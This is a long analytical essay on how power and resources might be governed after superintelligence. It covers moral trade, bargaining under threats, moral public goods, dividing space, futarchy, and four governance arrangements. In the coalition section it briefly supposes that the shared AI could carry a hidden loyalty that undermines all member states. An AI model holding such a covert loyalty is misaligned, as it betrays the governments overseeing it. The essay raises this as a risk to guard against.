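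Even direct opponents can trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it, their donations would roughly cancel out. Both would rather the whole $2,000 went to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The trade can work even if each thinks their own side uses money twice as effectively as the other. Each then values the two political donations together at $500 to their own campaign, and should accept the deal if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for the campaign.

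MacAskill's main hope for a near-best future, which he repeated in the interview with 80,000 Hours, is that a minority with the right moral view will make trades like these with everyone else.

### When both sides can gain

Suppose two groups each control half of all resources. One wants as much bliss as possible, and the other as much wisdom as possible. If each uses its own half, each gets 50% of what it could achieve with everything. But they could also use all the resources to create beings who are both blissful and wise. If each group considers this mixture 90% as good as its ideal, each gets 90%.

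The gain is large because the groups want different things from the same resources. Forethought gives an even easier case, in which most people want a pleasant common-sense utopia and a small group wants the greatest total happiness. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also trade if some want resources nearby or soon and others don't mind distance or delay, or if they differ in how much risk they accept.

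Two groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes have nothing to trade. If Annie and Bob both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, no act of worship will satisfy both. Either could make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, even though Annie and Bob have much more in common with each other. The same difficulty affects linear views, which no amount of resources can fully satisfy. If two such views also have very specific ideals, any mixture of the two ideals will probably be poor by both standards.

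This matters because rich people may satisfy all their limited wants and then spend the rest of their money on unlimited ones. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic aims, altruists will make up about 1% of people with linear preferences of any kind. If everyone with linear preferences were equally rich and found nothing to trade, the altruists would control about 1% of the group's resources and achieve about 1% of what they could with all of those resources.

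Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, reply that this treats the total as fixed. Even groups with linear and incompatible aims can specialise and exchange what they learn. One civilisation might study propulsion while another studies how to turn matter into computers. Both would benefit from having the results sooner, because more galaxies move out of reach each year.

How much groups would gain from trading knowledge depends on what they discover. Learning how to reach other galaxies sooner would add little, since galaxies last for billions of years, but a method that doubled what people could do with each star would double the value of the future on both views. Each discovery helps only once, though, and civilisations with equally good AI may have little to teach one another. So trade in knowledge could make every group much better off without bringing any of them close to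 its ideal.

### Why moral trade is rare

Two people who trade apples for money can check what they got, but Victoria can't watch every meal Paul eats. She needs confidence that he is keeping the agreement, which Ord calls factual trust. Friends may simply believe each other, while strangers could check receipts once a year or each deposit money they would lose if they broke the deal.

She also needs what he calls counterfactual trust, meaning confidence that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. No contract can guarantee this, and Paul may not know himself. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts and to find trades that people would overlook. That would largely solve the problem of factual trust, but it would solve the problem of counterfactual trust only if AI could also reliably predict what people would have done without the deal.

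The best-known real cases involve votes. In the American presidential election of 2000, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in states where the result was certain. Each person in a pair voted for the other's candidate, so Gore gained votes where they might matter and Nader's national total stayed the same. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, but in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that the practice was legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the matched money to charity instead. The Federal Election Commission split three to three on the legal questions, and the site closed before anyone could trade.

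Trades can also harm outsiders. Two parties in a parliament might exchange votes so that each gets the law it cares about most, at the expense of a third party that opposes both laws. Ord thinks such harm is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of every outlook take part. But people with nothing to offer can't take part, and neither can animals or future generations, so their interests count only if somebody else is willing to give something up for them.

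### What happens if the talks fail

Two groups that could both gain from a deal still have to agree on how to divide the gain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that they should choose the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

*(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)*

Here *u₁* and *u₂* are what the two sides get under the agreement, and *d₁* and *d₂* are what they get if the talks fail. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It never selects an agreement when another available one would be better for both sides. It treats sides in identical positions alike. Its result doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures value, which is useful because nobody knows how to compare a unit of bliss with a unit of wisdom. Finally, removing an option that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result.

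In the example with bliss and wisdom, each group gets 0.5 without a deal and 0.9 with one. Suppose they can also shift value between them one for one, for instance by making the beings slightly more blissful and slightly less wise, so that the total is always 1.8. The first group then gets

*u₁ = (1.8 + d₁ − d₂) / 2*

and the second gets the rest:

| What happens if talks fail | Fallbacks | Agreement |
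|---|---|---|
| Each group uses its own half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| The first group has 60% of resources | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.0 and 0.8 |
| The first group wrecks some of what the second has | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1.0 and 0.8 |
| It does more damage, at some cost to itself | 0.4 and 0.2 | 1.0 and 0.8 |

Only the difference between the fallbacks affects the result. A group can therefore gain as much by worsening the other side's fallback as by improving its own, even if doing so would also hurt itself. The formula also takes as given the distribution of power when the talks begin, so a group that had conquered its share the year before would get the same terms as if it had earned it.

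It also matters when people bargain. Most people today want a comfortable life much more than they want distant galaxies, so a bargain made now could give them nearly everything they want and leave the galaxies for others. According to Forethought, once everyone is comfortable, people may want ever more of whatever remains, and it will be much harder to satisfy them all.

### Threats

In the last two rows of the table, the first group does better because it can do damage, even though it creates nothing. Both sides of an ordinary trade are glad they met, but the victim of a threat would rather the other side had never existed, whether or not the victim gives in.

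Moral trade can encourage a mild form of this. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that Victoria will pay him to stop. Ord expects such behaviour to reduce the benefits of moral trade but not to make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if the offers did more harm than good. This is a good answer when the buyer can simply refuse to pay, but it doesn't help against someone who has already promised to create suffering unless he gets paid, because refusing then triggers the harm.

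If threats were carried out and 1% of all resources went into producing suffering, a moral view that gave each unit of suffering a hundred times the weight of a unit of happiness would hold that the suffering slightly outweighed the good produced by the other 99%. Forethought points out that even a moral view that limited resources can satisfy might count bad things separately, up to their own limit. In a universe with billions of galaxies, even a small share of resources might reach both limits. If the limits are equally large, the future would then be worth nothing on balance, however many happy people lived in it.

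Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. Trade would then steadily shift power to ruthless people, much as contests for sole power do.

A law against extortion is the obvious remedy, but groups that profit from threats have no reason to agree to it, and Forethought isn't sure that such a law would be stable. Little has been published about threats, partly because discussing them may give people ideas. In 2018 Tobias Baumann suggested that an AI could protect itself by adopting a "surrogate goal" of preventing something harmless, and giving that goal as much weight as preventing suffering. An extortionist would then threaten to cause the harmless thing instead, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. But the extortionist must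 believe that the AI really has this goal, and the AI could still lose resources by giving in.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that societies should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. If they succeeded, trade could produce a near-best future on every kind of view that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. The future would still fall short on linear views unless their holders started with a large share of resources or the views turned out to be unusually compatible.

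### Goods that everyone values and nobody buys

Trade between two equal groups can at most double what each has, because neither can get more than everything it wants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, describes a kind of agreement that could produce far larger gains.

If a million people each owned a distant galaxy, each could fill it with simulations of himself, which nobody else would value, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody would value. Each person would value a galaxy of civilisations, whoever owned it, a thousandth as much as a galaxy of simulations of himself. If they decided separately, they would all choose simulations of themselves. If they all switched, each would give up one galaxy of simulations and get a million galaxies of civilisations, which together would be worth a thousand times as much to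 him.

In general, if each of *N* people values a dollar spent on the common good at a fraction *a* of a dollar spent on themselves, nobody buys it alone while *a* is below 1. An agreement that binds everyone turns each person's dollar into *N* dollars, so all of them gain if

*a × N > 1*

The difference between *a* and *aN* also explains why rich people might vote for taxes to help the poor although they give little to charity. *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) describes a society of nobles and peasants. Suppose a dollar does 1,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble, and each noble cares about a peasant a ten-thousandth as much as about himself. Giving away a dollar is then worth ten cents to him, so he keeps it. If a tax takes a dollar from each of 1,000 nobles and gives the money to peasants, each noble loses one dollar but values the total benefit to the peasants at $100.

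Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also work through an example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Everyone wants basic goods such as food and shelter, but wants each extra unit less than the last. Beyond basic goods, each person values a dollar of personal luxuries five billion times as much as a dollar of the common good.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Personal luxuries | Common good |
|---|---|---|---|
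| One person who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Because so many people are paying, the common good becomes cheap enough for each of them that they even cut their spending on basic goods from $400 to $100. If there were fewer than five billion people, they would still spend nothing on the common good.

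This argument for spreading power widely requires people to share some moral aim and to want an unlimited amount of it, but they don't have to be very generous. If people gave a fixed 2% of their income to good causes, their donations would do more good when the price of doing good fell, but they wouldn't give more. Forethought thinks many people behave roughly like this today, because they seldom change how much they give when they learn that a charity is unusually effective.

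If people want only a limited amount for themselves, concentrating power can increase spending on the common good. A dictator could satisfy one person's wants and spend the rest on the common good, whereas 10 billion people might each satisfy their own wants first. In most of the cases Forethought tested, people who could make binding agreements did best and people who couldn't did worst, with the dictator in between. So spreading power without giving people a way to act together may reduce spending on shared moral aims.

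The gains also depend on what people agree to do. They might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave whole galaxies untouched as nature reserves. People may also prefer to make deals within a smaller group. A nationalist who values his country's good a hundred times as much as everyone's would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide.

### Contracts or taxes

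Each person in the million-galaxy example does best if everyone else pays and he doesn't. He would still benefit if he refused, because he values the mere existence of the civilisations. One answer is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Then nobody can enjoy the result without paying, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If each of 1,000 people is 99.9% likely to sign, the chance that they all sign is only 37%.

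A contract that needs 90% of the signatures can still take effect if a few people refuse, but each person can then refuse in the hope that enough others will sign. Forethought considers 1,000 people who each value a dollar of the common good at one cent, and who each pay a dollar if they sign and at least 900 people do so. Success would be worth $9 to each person. If everyone is equally likely to sign, and each is indifferent between signing and refusing, the contract succeeds only a third of the time. With 100 million people who value each dollar at a thousandth of a cent, success would be worth $900 to each person for a one-dollar payment, but its probability is one in 100,000. These calculations assume that people decide once and simultaneously. Repeated rounds in which everyone can see who has paid might do better, but Forethought has studied them less.

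Advanced technology could let people avoid paying for the common good by changing what they care about. If a woman expects an organiser to offer a deal to everyone who cares about the common good, she could alter her own mind so that she stops caring. The organiser would then have no reason to include her, and the others would pay for something she used to want. This is an excellent result by the values she held before the change. But everyone else has the same incentive, and if they all change themselves, nobody will pay for the common good.

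The organiser could announce in advance that the deal must include everybody who ever cared. Making oneself stop caring would then destroy the deal, so nobody would want to do it. But a participant could do this before the announcement, so each side would have a reason to commit first. People already do something similar when they avoid reading about suffering that they might feel obliged to relieve.

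Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for. This fits the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, in which a vote preserved the shared pool reliably only when it bound everybody. But a tax takes money from people who don't value the good at all, and a minority whose moral aims differ may pay for years without getting anything it wants. Voluntary contracts would avoid both problems if somebody could make them work.

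Goldstein and Salib give a reason to expect democracies to spend on public goods. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If he needs the support of 1,000 officers, he can give each of them $1 million. If he needs 25 million voters, he can give each only $40, and a road or a research programme that benefits everyone may win more support. But this theory is about goods that people enjoy themselves. Voters who care a little about distant civilisations may still prefer a politician who offers better roads, so they would need to vote on moral goods separately or choose representatives who care about such goods.

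The authority would also have to be able to tax people who own galaxies. If they could refuse to pay, it would depend on voluntary contributions again. An authority that could force them to pay would be one of the most powerful bodies in history, and whoever captured it could spend everyone's money on private ends.

### Decisions that go together

Forethought describes a way to avoid free-riding without contracts or taxes. The universe may be so vast that it contains enormous numbers of beings who reason much as we do. If someone spends her money on the common good, that is evidence that these beings do too. If she spends it on simulations of herself, they probably spend theirs on simulations of themselves, which she doesn't value. Someone who treats such evidence as a reason to act would therefore fund the common good, even though she can't influence the others. She couldn't free-ride on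 them, because her refusal to pay would be evidence that they refused too. Even a world dictator would have this reason to fund the common good.

MacAskill and his co-authors disagree about how strong the effect is. Beings who reason like us may also share our more personal aims, and then they could produce something we value without giving those aims up. The argument also works only for people who accept this theory of choice, and many philosophers think a decision should depend on what it causes rather than what it indicates. The distant beings might agree with us only on useful things such as survival and knowledge, which may not be what makes a future good. It would be unwise to let a dictator take power in the hope that he will find the argument convincing.

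### Dividing up space

Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, trade leads to an efficient result, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But an efficient result need not be good. If one man owns everything and wants to keep it, the result is efficient without any trade. Economists have also proved that ideal markets can reach any efficient result from a suitable starting distribution. If AI makes bargaining almost free, as Goldstein and Salib expect, the main question left will be who starts with what.

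That question matters most in space. Almost all the resources that people could ever use lie outside the solar system, so Forethought describes decisions about who owns them as decisions about almost everything that will ever happen. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way. If it were divided equally among the 8 billion people alive today, each would get the equivalent of two and a half large galaxies.

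An auction would divide it differently. If buyers paid roughly $500 trillion for all those galaxies, as much as everything people own today is worth, each galaxy would cost about $25,000. Someone with a billion dollars could buy 40,000. Many people couldn't afford one, and unborn people couldn't bid. The forum post *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a published scenario with a similar outcome, in which the distribution of wealth before advanced AI turns into permanent ownership of the cosmos. Some people in that scenario form a lasting underclass, though they are rich by the standards of 2026.

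The auction would not produce this inequality if everyone first received the same number of tokens good only for buying galaxies. People who care about distant places would then get more of them, and people who prefer something nearby could get that instead. Selling early for ordinary money also risks an absurdly low price. If a few buyers got most of the universe for 1% of the world's wealth, a later government might well declare the sale unfair and cancel it.

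Equal shares can also end up in few hands if people can sell them immediately. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many poor people sold theirs cheaply, and the managers and investors who bought them gained control of large firms. A society could prevent this by leasing galaxies for limited periods and dividing the rent equally. Alaska has similarly paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. People born after the leases began would also receive rent, and they could change the terms when a lease ended.

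The simplest rule gives ownership to whoever arrives first. MacAskill thinks something like this is fairly likely to happen by default and worries that there might be very few owners. Goldstein and Salib worry less, because first owners don't usually stay dominant. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, for example, once dominated its industry and no longer exists. Owners who can't use a resource well have a reason to sell it to someone who can, and those who hoard it encourage others to invent substitutes. Goldstein and Salib argue that common ownership gives nobody enough reason to put resources to use, and that very small holdings let any one owner block a project that needs every holding. They therefore prefer medium-sized private holdings, even if these go to whoever arrives first.

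History supports them less than it seems to. The market needed a strong state's help against Standard Oil, which a court broke up in 1911. Drillers could also find oil elsewhere, but there is no known substitute for matter and energy in general. Their objection to small holdings is also weak, because an equal share would be more than two galaxies. The better objection to equal private shares is that 8 billion independent owners might never pay for the moral goods they all value.

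A first-come rule also rewards speed, even when racing wastes resources. If ten equally capable groups race for a prize worth 100, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning and may be willing to spend up to 10. Together they could spend 100, the full value of the prize.

All these schemes assume that someone can enforce ownership. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if one group conquered another's galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years. Courts that punish crimes afterwards would be useless at such distances. The alternative in the title is to send a superintelligent guard with every spacecraft. Whoever wrote the guards' instructions before departure would in effect set property law for the universe, and nobody could easily correct it later.

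### Betting on policies

Markets can help people choose policies as well as divide resources, because prices combine knowledge that no single person has. A farmer who expects a drought buys grain, and the higher price signals a possible shortage to people who know nothing about the weather. Goldstein and Salib doubt that even a superintelligent planner could replace this process, because people reveal much of what they know about their own wants only when they choose between real offers.

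Robin Hanson, the critic of the long reflection, has proposed a form of government called futarchy that relies on such prices. Its slogan is to vote on values but bet on beliefs. Voters elect representatives who define a measure of national welfare, which might include income, health, leisure and the state of the environment. Traders then bet on what the measure will be if the country adopts a proposed policy, and separately on what it will be if it doesn't. If the first price is clearly higher, the policy becomes law. The authorities cancel the bets on the option not chosen and return the money.

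The main technical objection is that these prices may reflect what tends to accompany a policy, not what the policy causes. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and the welfare measure will be 100 in a boom and 60 in a slump. Officials with inside knowledge of the economy are considering a monument that would lower welfare by 5 in either case. They approve it 80% of the time when a boom is coming and 20% of the time when a slump is. Approval therefore makes a boom more likely in traders' eyes, and accurate traders will expect welfare of 87 if officials approve the monument and 68 if they reject it. Comparing these prices would suggest that the monument adds 19 points, although it actually subtracts 5.

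Officials would have no such discretion if prices alone made the decision. But early buyers would still know that their bets will count only if the policy wins, and that it may win because of late news that has nothing to do with its merits. One remedy is to decide a small share of cases by lottery, perhaps one in 20, and pay out only on bets about those. The lottery's result doesn't depend on whether a boom is coming, so the prices would measure the policy's effect. But the government would sometimes have to adopt a policy that the market expected to be disastrous, which would be indefensible if the policy were irreversible.

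Trials of futarchy have so far been small. MetaDAO, a blockchain project, has used a version of it since 2023. Traders bet on what the project's token will be worth if a proposal passes and if it fails, and the proposal passes if the first price is higher by a set margin. In 2025 the blockchain network Optimism had forecasters using play money pick projects for grants, alongside its usual committee. The forecasters greatly overestimated how much the projects would grow. In both trials the organisers had chosen a simple financial goal beforehand, so neither shows whether a country could agree on a measure of welfare, or how politicians would distort that measure once every law depended on it.

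The long-run future is an especially hard subject for betting. At an interest rate of 5%, a promise of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $58 today, so hardly anyone would do research to win such a bet. Traders could bet instead on what a panel will think in ten years, but then they would be predicting the panel's opinions rather than the long-run outcome itself.

Futarchy gives everybody an equal vote on goals, but traders with more money can move prices further. Hanson replies that anyone who pushes a price away from the truth offers easy profits to better-informed traders. In a laboratory experiment that he and two colleagues published in 2006, manipulators didn't make prices less accurate, but the participants had similar sums to trade with. A company that expected to make $10 billion from a policy could afford to lose $1 billion on raising the policy's price, and better-informed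 traders would need enough money to bet against the company to correct the price.

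## Four possible arrangements judged on all four questions

People vote, debate and trade within a larger arrangement that determines who may take part and who enforces the result. Possible arrangements for a world with superintelligence range from a single ruler to thousands of independent communities. Four of them show how answering one of the four questions limits the answers to the others.

### One leader who promises to consult everyone later

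Suppose a company or state gets so far ahead in AI that nobody can stop it, and its leaders promise to consult the rest of humanity once the danger has passed. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), that company or state might be able to disarm every other army without bloodshed, prevent rivals from building superintelligence and take control of resources in space. It could also give power back, for example by sharing its AI with other governments, but nobody could force it to.

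A restrained leader could do some good. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* asks how a small group with this much power could use it without tragic results, and rejects an immediate, binding popular vote on every aspect of the future. The group could instead stop others from causing a catastrophe and leave lasting decisions for later. That would give supporters of the long reflection much of the delay they want, without any negotiation.

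But the promise depends on the people who make it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the leaders mean it, and a 5% chance each year that they change their minds or are replaced by someone who never made the promise. After 20 years, the chance that it still holds is 0.8 × 0.95²⁰, or about 29%. As Wiblin reports in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill also expects people with total power to reflect less on their values, because reflection tends to come from dealing with others.

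A company would be easier to restrain than a state, since its own government could take it over by force. Other countries could restrain a state only with threats, such as going to war or withholding chipmaking machines. Forethought still prefers a government project, because nobody designed company boards to hold political power, and a chief executive could outmanoeuvre the directors. In both cases, outsiders need a veto or some other real control before the project's lead becomes decisive.

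### A coalition of democracies

MacAskill proposed a way to give them such control in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Several countries would build superintelligence together through an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the satellite project that began under temporary agreements. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses.

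The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies, and members would agree not to train any AI with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved.

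The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, and later members and investors could buy the remaining 23%. Governments would vote in proportion to what they own, while companies could own shares but not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values the AI should have and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders.

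The requirement for the founders' consent matters because, without it, the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone. Before anyone buys the last 23%, the United States would own 52 of the 77 percentage points already allocated. If only those counted, it would have 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the consent requirement.

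Other safeguards are physical. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and any founder's leaders could switch off every data centre. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that only six founders together could unlock them. In a footnote to the forum version, Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the shared switches. He suggests instead that each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those, but that would leave the American chips running. Because a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, encryption would protect stored copies better than copies already running in American data centres.

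The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity. India, with almost 18%, would get about 0.9% of the project without paying. Forethought concedes that this arrangement is unjust to most people but thinks it may be the only form of international control the United States would accept.

Forethought also argues that a global democracy would add little, since most beings with moral status are future people, animals or digital minds, and it wouldn't represent them either. But failing to represent some beings is no reason to leave out billions of people who can speak for themselves. Forethought further argues that going from one ruler to 100 million people adds far more moral variety than going from 100 million to 8 billion. But headcount is a poor measure of variety. No founding country is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and none has a Muslim majority, so whole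 moral traditions would have few representatives.

Countries' votes would be fixed so that no country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed, which is one reason to make the arrangement temporary. Permanent terms would replace it five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

### Whether the democracies would all fail together

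MacAskill thinks that even with only five democracies, it is unlikely that all of them would become authoritarian during the transition. If each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of some event that turns all five authoritarian at once. The probability becomes

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.03%*

This is more than 150 times as high, and adding members hardly helps, because with ten countries it would still be 5%. Such an event is easy to imagine. Forethought warns that people's traditional bargaining power may shrink, and if AI replaces soldiers and workers, it could do so in every rich country within a few years. The project could also create a common cause, because all its members would depend on the same AI and a hidden loyalty in it could undermine them all.

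The voting shares matter as much as the number of members. Since the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, the chance that an authoritarian government would control them is the chance that the United States becomes authoritarian, which is 20% in this example. Major decisions are much safer if they need the support of six founders. If the risks are independent, the chance that the United States and at least five of the other eight all become authoritarian is about 0.2%. A common cause would raise this to about 5% as well, and democratic allies might also give in to American pressure. The coalition therefore protects well against one country becoming authoritarian, but offers little protection against a cause that affects all of them.

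### Shutting out rivals

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said people on Twitter had called the plan dystopian because a project led by the United States would have to get rid of its competitors to stay ahead. He asked whether this wasn't a perfect setting for a power grab. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. Countries that stopped training powerful AI would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty, while those that continued would lose all trade in AI products.

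MacAskill answered that this was the main worry about such a project and called it "a huge tension". But he thought the project would probably arise only where the alternative was an American government monopoly, which he considered much more dangerous. He was agnostic about whether the project would be better than regulated private companies.

His reply works if the American monopoly is the alternative. It is not a reason to replace several competing companies with one project, and a campaign for the coalition could persuade politicians to centralise AI development and then keep it under national control. MacAskill has also become more hesitant. In Forethought's forum version, he explains that improvements in AI software may speed up less than he had thought, and that ordinary commercial reasons may lead companies to learn how to make AI do what they intend. Either would make a monopoly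 less necessary.

The plan could also bring the danger sooner, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill would accept AGI arriving earlier if its developers could then stop and start as needed, but that trade is good only if they actually stop.

### Private property without a global authority

In a competitive world, no authority would stand above states and companies, and owners could use their chips, robots and land more or less as they liked. No single government could ruin everything, people could try many ways of living, and trade would let them gain from their differences.

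This arrangement lasts only while nobody gets too far ahead. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said many people once expected AI to go from below human level to superintelligence within weeks or days. His colleagues' best guess is now closer to five years of progress in one year, though they still put the chance of a massive leap at perhaps 10 or 20%. Even at the slower speed, a company that began the year with a three-month lead could soon have a lead of 15 months of ordinary progress. Suppliers and governments could try to preserve the balance. MacAskill said Nvidia already limits how many chips it sells to any one company.

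A competitive world also has to start with some division of ownership. A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objected that private investment in AI companies could give their founders and early investors extra ownership of the universe. Another commenter thought the model could work, but only if regulators made the companies spend most of the investment on safety research, and if existing owners ended up with much smaller shares. In a competitive world, nobody could impose such conditions on every company.

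Wolff observes in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia* that a minimal state with a pure free market can look like a nightmare to people who can't support themselves, such as the old, the sick and the poor. If AIs did nearly all paid work, almost everyone without property would be unable to support themselves. Charity or a national government might keep them comfortable, but they would have little influence on what owners did with the rest of the universe.

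### Many communities with free exit

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick proposed a framework in which people could found communities with almost any rules, provided that members could leave and nobody imposed a way of life on outsiders. He thought people differ too much for one community to be best for everyone. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Essential Scholars, 2023) explains that he also thought it enormously unlikely that anybody could design one ideal pattern for society in advance, even if it existed.

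Scott Alexander developed a similar idea in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), where the communities live on separate islands. In his essay on viatopia, MacAskill treats both as possible viatopias and compares them with his own "morally exploratory world", in which the best societies win out over time because people choose to live in them.

Free exit works by making communities compete for members. If Dana contributes 10 units a year to her community and another would give her 8 to join, her own community has to offer about 8 to keep her. But no community makes such offers to a person who contributes nothing. If AI made human work almost worthless, most people would be free to leave but would have nowhere to go, unless some communities had to admit them.

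Leaving is also rarely free. A dissatisfied member leaves only if

*value of life elsewhere − value of life here > cost of leaving*

so a community can treat its members worse than its rivals do, by up to the cost of leaving. If moving costs Dana 5 units, her community could offer her 4 instead of 8 and still keep her. For a digital mind stored on its community's computers, the cost could be unlimited, because it can't leave unless the owners transfer it.

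Someone therefore has to protect the right to leave. Nozick gives this job to a minimal state, which would also stop communities from attacking one another (Natural Rights Libertarian, *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*). But a state that can make any community let its members leave must be stronger than every community, including any with its own superintelligence. On a world scale, such a state would be a singleton (a single highest authority), though its powers would be narrow. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, concludes that the framework would need something like a democratic world federation. He adds that people also need land and resources to found new communities, and states already own nearly all the land.

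Children are an even harder case, because they never chose to join. Natural Rights Libertarian raises the possibility that parents in an isolated community neglect their children's education so badly that the children never hear of other ways to live and couldn't cope with them if they did. The central authority could require schooling and pay for young people to move. But a religious community may think that knowledge of the outside world would destroy its way of life, so the authority would have to override the community's objections.

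Ramsahoye warns that communities that can create minds could make members who never want to leave. The right to leave would then be worthless, even if everyone were free to use it. Such communities could also outgrow the rest. If a community begins with 1,000 members and attracts 10% more each year, it will have about 2,600 after ten years. If another begins with 1,000 digital members and doubles them every year, it will have more than a million. The largest societies would then be the ones that copied their members fastest, rather than the ones that people chose. The authority could require that every new mind be able to understand the alternatives and to want to leave if others mistreat it. That rule would be sensible, but it would make the authority the judge of which minds people may create.

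Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of Ramsahoye's article, points out that if communities remain completely open, one culture might absorb all the others. A community can protect its culture from a more persuasive one by closing its borders and filtering information, but doing so traps its members and keeps better ideas out. Aggarwal doesn't know whether any defence could stop manipulation and still let honest arguments through.

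### The arrangements compared

This table assumes that each arrangement works roughly as its supporters intend. The judgements are rough, and the reasons matter more than the labels.

| | How widely is power spread? | Which beings hold it? | Can irreversible decisions wait? | How do people decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | Poor: a few people can override everyone | Poor: the leader chooses whom to include | Mixed: the leader can stop others from rushing, but nobody can stop the leader | Poor: others have a say only if the leader allows it |
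| Coalition of democracies | Mixed: the United States controls ordinary decisions, but its partners can block major ones | Poor: the founders represent 9% of humanity, and no animals, AIs or future people have seats | Good: the project can slow down, and its own terms are temporary | Mixed: major decisions need broad consent, but votes depend on ownership |
| Private property | Mixed: there are many owners at first, but probably fewer later | Poor: those who own nothing have little influence | Poor: any owner can act before the others agree | Mixed: trade benefits those who take part, but nobody can make them pay for shared goods |
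| Communities with exit | Good: many groups govern themselves, and members can leave | Mixed: many outlooks have a home, but children and created minds may be trapped | Poor: a minimal state can't forbid an irreversible step that violates nobody's rights | Mixed: people can choose their community's rules, but have no common procedure for shared choices |

### Where the four questions conflict

No arrangement does well on all four questions, partly because the aims themselves conflict. Making everyone wait requires giving someone the power to stop those who won't. Suppose 20 groups could each launch a fleet to the stars, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any given year despite an agreement to wait. The chance that at least one launches is 18% a year. If an authority cut this to 1% but had a 5% chance each year of abusing its power, the total yearly risk of a launch or an abuse would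 be about 6%. If only three groups could launch, the risk without an authority would be 3%, and creating one would double it. These totals treat an abuse and a launch as equally bad, but a permanent tyranny could be far worse, which is a reason to limit the number of groups able to launch rather than create a powerful enforcer.

Including more kinds of beings makes agreement harder. If each group independently accepts a proposal 90% of the time, five groups all accept it 59% of the time, and ten groups 35% of the time. Majority voting avoids this problem, but the newcomers may lose every vote. Inclusion can also change what the majority wants. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project like MacAskill's. Even 31% is a large share, which is a reason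 to protect elections and courts from any majority. Excluding countries is also dangerous, because one that expects to lose everything may steal the AI or attack its data centres.

Markets preserve the advantages people start with, and waiting can increase them because differences in saving and returns compound. A society that delays dividing up wealth until it knows more about fairness may find the largest owners have become too powerful to tax. If it redistributes early, it has to act on its current moral views. Unequal starting wealth is also a problem for the coalition, because its members' votes depend on what they could afford to buy, and for the communities, because rich people can move more easily than poor ones.

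Spreading power widely also achieves less if the holders can't act together. In most of Forethought's examples of moral public goods, people who couldn't make binding agreements did worse than a dictator. Thousands of communities might all want to preserve a distant galaxy or help digital minds in need, yet each might wait for the others to fund it. Forethought's remedy is a tax for goods that people vote for, but Nozick's minimal state may tax people only to protect their rights. If it could tax communities for shared moral aims, they would no longer be free to keep their resources for their own aims.

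### Which weights change the ranking

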